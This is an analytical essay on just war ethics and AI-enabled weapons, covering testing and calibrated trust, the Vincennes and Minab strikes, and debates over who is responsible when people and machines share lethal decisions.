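In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic argue that a state preparing for war must reduce the risk of starting an unjust war and of killing unjustly during one. AI raises both risks because current systems are often brittle, meaning they fail outside the circumstances they were designed for, and opaque, meaning they cannot explain their output in terms an operator understands. In a crisis, an adversary may not know whether a machine's behavior reflects a human decision, and may assume hostile intent. In combat, small mistakes can grow faster than people can intervene.

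The testing they require before fielding includes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specifications, and validation, which checks whether those specifications serve the user's goals. If Central Command staff expected Maven to detect old intelligence but nobody had written that task into its specifications, the software could have passed verification and failed validation.

Testing should give commanders and operators good grounds for trust. Regan and Davidovic borrow a distinction from Heather Roff and David Danks between two kinds of trust. Predictability-based trust is confidence that a system will work as expected. Values-based trust is confidence that it will act in line with ethical principles, even in unforeseen situations. People usually place values-based trust in other people whose values they know, so it is hard to extend to a machine. A targeting program might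 predictably find every launcher while failing to account for the families living next door. Regan and Davidovic want testers to build ethical and legal requirements into the tests, so that users can expect a system to perform lawfully as well as reliably. That aim is sensible, but the result is closer to predicting a wider range of behavior than to trusting a machine's values.

Their practical standard is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as far as its performance in the situation at hand warrants. A commander might accept the software's labels in open desert, where tests went well, but demand a second source in a port city. Since testers can try only a fraction of the possible conditions, Regan and Davidovic propose several further safeguards:

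- Testing should continue throughout the weapon's life, with new tests when it enters a new environment or changes substantially.
- For high-risk uses, testers should prefer data from actual conditions to simulations.
- Forces should field a weapon gradually, starting with a few functions and adding others as evidence accumulates, much as hospitals give junior doctors more independence over time.
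- Testers should compare each AI component with a human or another alternative, and reject the AI if the alternative works better.
- Designers should make sure that a system which fails does so without causing harm.

Tests of the software alone might not have prevented the Minab strike, since the old record came from an intelligence database. But Regan and Davidovic also call for testing people and machines together, including trials with real users in realistic scenarios. Testers could plant outdated records in such a trial and count how many are approved. These trials matter more now because Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Staff may come to assume that a record is accurate because the AI has not flagged it.

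Private companies build many of the components, so it is difficult for the military to gather enough data to test a whole system. In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) criticizes AI companies for drawing their "red lines" around extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. She thinks this diverts attention from the decision support tools the companies are helping to build now.

Rivalry can also lead states to cut testing short. A security dilemma arises when one state's military investment makes others feel less secure, so they invest more too. Regan and Davidovic expect AI to make this worse because rivals cannot see each other's software and a state may fear that a faster enemy would cripple it before it could respond. Each side then has a reason to field weapons before it has finished testing them. They advise states to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" or of decisive advantage, to commit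 publicly to testing and share general information about their methods, and perhaps later to accept some inspection. O'Connor reports that in January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, instead promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy.

Regan and Davidovic say that a public commitment to testing can serve as a "costly signal" to rivals. But a government can easily make such a promise, and rivals have little way of knowing whether it has kept it. Inspection would make the promise more credible, but it could expose military secrets.

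### Explanations that people can use

The tanker case shows why Regan, in his Lieber Institute essay, calls for a different explanation for each role. An engineer trying to fix the software may need to know which image features produced the tanker's score. An operator needs to know that the shed roof hid half the vehicle and that the score is less reliable in such cases. A commander needs to know what other evidence supports the target, how old it is, and how the system has performed in similar places.

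The commander must also be able to justify the strike under the law of war. This means explaining why the vehicle is a military objective and why the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, which a score of 0.83 from the system does not do. The commander needs evidence that someone can check, but does not need to understand every calculation.

Regan uses the case of the USS *Vincennes* to show how design affects this judgment. In 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its system correctly showed that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported that it was descending and sending a military one. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Regan looks further back, to the design of the display, which showed altitude but not its rate of change, so the crew had to work out the rate during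 a firefight. A systems engineer had suggested adding it, but the designers did not. People can misjudge a situation even when the machine has the right data, if it presents that data in a form they cannot use under pressure.

### When speed is the aim

Speed has military value because a mobile launcher may drive away within minutes, and a commander who waits for a second source may lose it. But a test in which reviewers handle 20 files a day is weak evidence of how they will perform with 400. Testers would have to measure how many errors reviewers miss at the pace commanders intend to use, and commanders would then have to cap the number of files and let the rest wait.

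Training can help reviewers use their time well, as the West Point results suggest, but it can't give them more time. Kahn and colleagues also warn that standard procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with senior leaders rather than a biased operator, and training the operator would not correct it.

Commanders are likely to resist a cap if they measure success by the number of strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Central Command's chief had reportedly said that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. A slower pace might therefore have hurt the campaign less than its opponents think.

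Shereshevsky argues that AI could increase destruction even if every target were reviewed perfectly, a problem he considers more profound than automation bias. Limited staff time has helped keep destruction below the legal maximum, and AI loosens that limit. In his illustration, people working without AI might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. A test that checks only whether each target is lawful would miss this problem. He suggests presuming an AI-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that his argument is theoretical and that armies without AI might cause just as much destruction.

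The conflict between speed and care is sharpest for targets that move. The Minab school was a fixed building on what Kaine describes as preselected target lists, and its use had changed years before the war. Staff could have checked it in advance without slowing any later attack. An army could do the same for every fixed site by refusing to strike unless someone has recently verified the site's file. That rule would not help with a launcher that appears for ten minutes, where commanders still have to decide how much uncertainty about civilians to accept for the sake of speed.

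## Who is responsible when people and machines share the work

When a commander accepts some uncertainty about civilians and the strike kills them, someone should answer for the deaths. For about twenty years, philosophers have worried that nobody may deserve the blame for harm done by machines that learn. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarizes a dilemma posed by Andreas Matthias. People ordinarily hold a machine's designer, owner or operator responsible for its errors, because that person controls how it works, but a machine that learns from experience may do things that none of them chose. Matthias concluded that society must either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or do without such machines.

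Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war. In his thought experiment, quoted in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft did this deliberately, not by mistake.

Regan's reply, in his Lieber Institute essay, takes only a few lines. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

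1. Harm from an AI-enabled weapon arises from many linked tasks that people and machines perform together.
2. No single task controls the whole system.
3. People answer for how they perform their own tasks.
4. Accountability can therefore rest on many people, and nobody has to find one person to bear all of it.

Regan's conclusion depends on the premise that people are responsible for their own tasks, though he never says so outright. He offers the argument only as "one response" to concern about responsibility gaps.

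### The USS *Vincennes*

Regan's main example predates modern AI. The crew of the *Vincennes* were fighting small armed Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when they mistook a climbing airliner for a descending F-14 fighter and feared it was about to attack. Relying on their report, the captain authorized the two missiles that killed all 290 people on the airliner.

The official investigation attributed the disaster to human error under stress. Regan agrees that people erred but adds that the display made one error more likely, because it showed altitude without its rate of change. If it read 7,000 feet and then 8,000 feet twenty seconds later (these figures are invented), an operator would have had to remember the first reading and its time, subtract, and divide to learn that the plane was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, all during a gun battle. A systems engineer had suggested an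 interface that would have shown the rate directly.

The display helps explain the belief that the plane was descending, but not the report of a military signal, since the equipment indicated a civilian one.

Regan uses the case to show where risks arise and does not say how much blame each person deserves. The following assessment goes beyond his text:

| Person | What they could have known | What they could have done |
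|---|---|---|
| The systems engineer | Crews would need to see quickly whether a plane was climbing | Propose a better display, as the engineer did |
| The designers | Without it, operators would have to do the sum themselves, perhaps in combat | Adopt the proposal, or test the display on crews under stress |
| The crew members who misreported | The correct altitude and signal, which the equipment gave | Compare two altitude readings and check the signal again |
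| The captain | The report came from people under great strain | Ask for a second check, if there was time |
| The officials who accepted the system | How crews performed with it in realistic exercises | Demand changes, or train crews to work around the flaw |

Everyone except the engineer had some chance to prevent the deaths, yet it is hard to say any of them deserves blame for all 290. The designers may have had decent reasons for leaving the feature out. The crew were under attack, and the captain acted on information he had some reason to trust. If each has a good enough excuse, there is very little blame to divide among them. Accountability can still be divided, because each can have a duty to explain what they did, even if the explanation clears them.

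It also matters that the right people are held responsible. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* defines a liability gap as a mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility, which includes cases where the law holds the wrong actor liable. If the Navy had punished only the sailors who misread the display, the designers would not have answered for their part in the error.

### Does sharing responsibility weaken it?

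The claim that harm arises from many linked tasks holds up well for real weapons, as the *Vincennes* and the Minab school strike both show. Even with Sparrow's aircraft, where no step in the targeting went wrong, somebody decided to send up a machine that might bomb surrendering soldiers. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from a US military studies center, Filler argues that commanders may not use a system whose behavior they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand. If they use it anyway, they are to blame for that choice. This narrows the gap to cases where people had good grounds to expect safe behavior and were wrong.

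No single task controls the whole system, but some people can prevent more than others. The captain could have stopped the attack by withholding the order, while the engineer could only make a suggestion and hope that others accepted it. People who could have blocked a bad outcome ought to answer for more, even though they couldn't have guaranteed a good one. Regan's essay doesn't draw this distinction, so it gives no guidance on how much responsibility each person bears.

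If people answer only for their own tasks, nobody answers for how the tasks fit together. In the Minab case, an analyst reportedly recorded changes at the school in a system that did not feed the main database, and Palantir said that finding flaws in the data was not its job. Each could say that they had done their own part. Filler warns that when software splits a lethal decision into data collection, classification, scoring and recommendation, the people doing this work may see themselves as technicians rather than as responsible for a death, and compares this to Hannah Arendt's account of bureaucracies that diluted responsibility through administrative routine. On this view, dividing the work can itself create the responsibility gap that Regan hopes to close.

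Yet Filler also argues that a distributed model "clarifies rather than dilutes accountability". Developers answer for design flaws they could foresee, operators for judging the situation, commanders for authorizing the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions around it. The two positions are compatible if the difference is whether someone assigns duties along with tasks before anything goes wrong. Filler's list still needs someone responsible for the connections, such as the link between an intelligence database and the software that draws on it.

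Criminal law poses a different difficulty because the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires that a person acted with intent and knowledge. A prosecutor cannot meet that requirement by adding together five people's carelessness. National military courts can punish negligence, but they must also prove it against an individual. International lawyers are still debating mistaken strikes, as in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. Regan writes about accountability in general, so the limits of criminal law do not refute him. But his approach relies mainly on inquiries, dismissals, compensation and redesign, which will disappoint anyone who thinks a wrongful killing calls for a criminal conviction.

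### Smith's fair shares

Regan's Stockdale Center colleague Smith (2022) argues in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* that people are responsible when an institution fairly assigns responsibility to them. This reverses the usual order, which is to work out what each person morally deserves and then design institutions to match.

Smith's example is a drone that clears a room ahead of soldiers and kills someone it misidentifies as a combatant. It senses things that people cannot easily interpret and decides too fast for its commander to step in, so holding the commander solely responsible would be unfair. Smith adds that such machines shape what soldiers can perceive and do, so the institutions that choose them influence every later decision. Civilians also need assurance that soldiers will not abuse their power, and the good character of individual soldiers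 cannot provide it.

Smith then distinguishes forms of accountability that people often treat as one. A company might have to compensate the victims, while the commander's career suffers and somebody else is criminally liable. In the *Vincennes* case, for example, the United States later compensated victims' families without admitting legal liability.

Smith uses John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold, to decide how responsibility should be divided. Someone sure of becoming an executive or a senior officer might choose rules that protect people at the top. Someone who might become a young lieutenant would insist that contractors, trainers and politicians also be held responsible, while someone who might become a designer would still hold the lieutenant partly responsible.

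Smith has seen current practice fail this test badly. Defense consultants use computer simulations of combat that indirectly influence which weapons the military buys and how it fights. The simulations Smith saw contained no civilians. The consultants' contribution to any later death is too remote for ordinary blame, but a new officer who has to use the resulting tools faces full blame.

This is an advance on Regan's essay, but it partly addresses a different question. An institution can decide who pays and who loses a promotion, but it cannot make an innocent person blameworthy. Smith's scheme can therefore fill a gap in accountability and still leave Sparrow's gap in blame. The people behind the veil are also members of the defense system. Smith counts civilians' rights among the values at stake but does not include civilians among the positions a person might turn out to hold. If the people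 behind the veil might turn out to be passengers on the airliner, they would probably demand generous compensation and an investigation independent of the Navy.

### The commander's share

Filler insists that commanders can delegate a task but never their responsibility for it. Under US Navy regulations, a captain who is asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision is still responsible for it. The Navy removes her from command because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her.

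"Command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in international criminal law, where a commander can be guilty if subordinates committed crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Because the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, it does not apply if software misidentifies a water tanker and no human acts criminally. Filler's principle is therefore better understood as a professional and moral one.

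This view is compatible with Regan's refusal to look for "a single agent to bear full accountability", because blame doesn't have to be divided among people. If an engineer hides a known flaw and an officer approves a strike without reading the file, each can be fully to blame. Likewise, the captain of the *Vincennes* could answer for everything his ship did while the designers answered for the display. Filler's maxim that "responsibility follows authority" leads to the same result, because the captain had no authority over the designers.

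Distributed and command responsibility can both apply, as long as some commander has authority over the parts that failed. That condition was hard to meet at Minab because an intelligence agency, Central Command and a private company each handled a different part of the work. The defense secretary is about the lowest official with authority over both the agency and the command. Few inquiries reach that high, which is another reason to name a less senior person who is responsible for how the parts connect.

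Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that a commander can exercise responsibility in advance. Filler describes a view gaining support in the United States and allied militaries that control means keeping a system's behavior within the commander's intent. For example, a commander might let a drone attack rocket launchers in one valley for one hour. If the drone stays within those limits but hits a tanker instead, the commander is responsible for having accepted a known risk of error.

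The argument works only if the commander knew the risk. Filler agrees and argues that commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. But their knowledge comes mostly from testers and manufacturers. If those people overstated the drone's accuracy, or if the drone left the valley because of a software fault, much of the blame shifts to them. Setting limits in advance keeps the commander responsible without relieving testers and manufacturers of their share.

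Time pressure can also excuse some people and not others. The sailors on the *Vincennes* were rushed because they were under fire, while a reviewer who must approve hundreds of files is rushed because senior officers chose the pace. The reviewer may have a fair excuse, but the officers do not. Human Rights Watch argues that a warring party that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the shortage as an excuse.

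### When every strike seems justified

Regan's "paradox of precision" is a hard case for his account because the harm may occur even when everyone does their task well. The publisher's two summaries of his 2024 interview describe the paradox differently. In *Autonomous Weapons*, total harm grows because confidence in AI leads to more strikes. In TalksOnLaw's introduction to the interview, the weapons are accurate, but civilians suffer mostly from the accumulated damage to housing, hospitals and utilities. That version requires neither AI nor more strikes.

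Total harm grows whenever the number of strikes rises by a larger factor than the harm per strike falls. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each on average, for a total of 200 deaths. If better software halves that average, but the army becomes more confident and carries out 300 strikes, the total rises to 300 deaths.

The infrastructure version is harder to see in any one file. In a hypothetical city, six electrical substations each supply both a military site and homes. The city's water pumps stop only if four substations fail. On the same night, four officers each approve a strike on a different substation, and each correctly writes in the file that the city can cope with losing that one. By morning the pumps have stopped. People fall ill weeks later, and no damage assessment of a single strike records the illnesses.

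In the substation case, whoever ran the target list is still at fault in the ordinary way, because they should have told each officer about the other strikes. But suppose everyone has full information and each of 300 strikes still passes a proportionality test. Then nobody on the path from sensor to bomb has done their task badly. The total harm results from a decision about how to fight the war, and those who chose the campaign's aims and pace are responsible for it. Regan's systems view can account for this because it includes the institutions above the targeting staff, but only if somebody has the task of tracking total harm and the authority to slow the campaign down.

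Lawyers usually judge proportionality one attack at a time, and according to the TalksOnLaw introduction, the law "has barely begun to account for" cumulative damage. Leaders may therefore be morally responsible for the total damage without having broken any rule. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* also addresses AI targeting and rising civilian harm.

### Training and moral burdens

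Regan concludes that people in specialized roles need extensive training to fully understand the technology and its proper uses. He also thinks different tasks raise different ethical problems. For example, an officer who sets a confidence threshold decides how many false alarms to tolerate, while an analyst decides whether a particular vehicle deserves a second look. A general course on the law of war would not prepare either of them well.

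A person can understand how a system works and still judge badly. Filler, drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, treats moral judgment as a skill that depends on practice and may decline when checklists and software prompts take over, which philosophers call moral deskilling. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023) presents a related argument by Sigurd Hovd that professional roles and institutions partly define military virtues and are therefore the most likely source of deskilling. If Hovd is right, an ethics course will do little for an officer whose job consists of approving a file every few seconds, and the army would have to change the job itself.

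The work can also injure the people who do it. Filler disputes the common belief that distance makes killing easy, because drone operators may watch a target for a long time and then see the result in detail. Some suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or witnessed something that violates their deepest values. Filler considers this distress a harm, but also a sign that people still take killing seriously, and is wary of technology meant to remove it. The distress may fall on the wrong person, such as an operator who feels guilty for years about a death that resulted mainly from a bad database. An inquiry that traces the error to its source could relieve some of that guilt, a practical benefit of Regan's approach that he doesn't mention.

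Regan has also written about the ethics of individual soldiers, separately from his work on AI. He and Kevin Mullaney, a naval officer and psychologist at the Naval Academy, published *One Minute in Haditha* (2019) and *Emotion, Ethics, and Military Virtues* (2024, listed by The Philosophy Paperboy). He spoke on a podcast, posted by Sears (2020) as *Emotional Intelligence*, about how junior officers can cultivate emotions that help them lead ethically. His PRIO profile also lists an article in the journal *Transnational Law & Contemporary Problems* but does not give its title.

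In a lecture at Oxford, Regan (2019) discussed the Haditha case, which involves no AI. In November 2005 a roadside bomb in Iraq killed a US Marine in a convoy. Less than a minute later, Sergeant Frank Wuterich shot five unarmed men, four students and their driver, who were standing by a car. Regan accepted that Wuterich's reason may have failed to restrain his anger and fear, but suggested that he also lacked the right emotion, a visceral aversion to killing innocent people. That aversion might have slowed him for the few seconds he needed to recall that a bomber would probably be moving away, or to ask the Iraqi soldiers in his unit to speak to the men.

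Regan drew on evidence from neuroscience that patients with damage to a part of the brain that processes emotion can often still reason in the abstract, yet make very bad practical decisions. He called applying this to moral judgment speculative. For training, he suggested that squad leaders teach troops about the lives of local people, to build empathy, and foster a professional identity that includes protecting the innocent. Other research gives some reason to practice under realistic strain. *Battlefield ethics training*, which proposes adding ethical scenarios to field exercises, cites findings that tired people are worse at noticing moral issues, although at least one study found no decline in the quality of their decisions.

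Given this work, Regan probably does not want shared accountability to replace individual blame. The abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *One Minute in Haditha* describes a view on which people can be responsible even for the emotions they habitually feel. Marines rehearsed their response to roadside bombs so often that they could react without thinking, and Wuterich recalled that his training took over. One can reasonably ask whether the Marine Corps had drilled restraint as thoroughly as reaction, but a failure to do so would not by itself excuse Wuterich.
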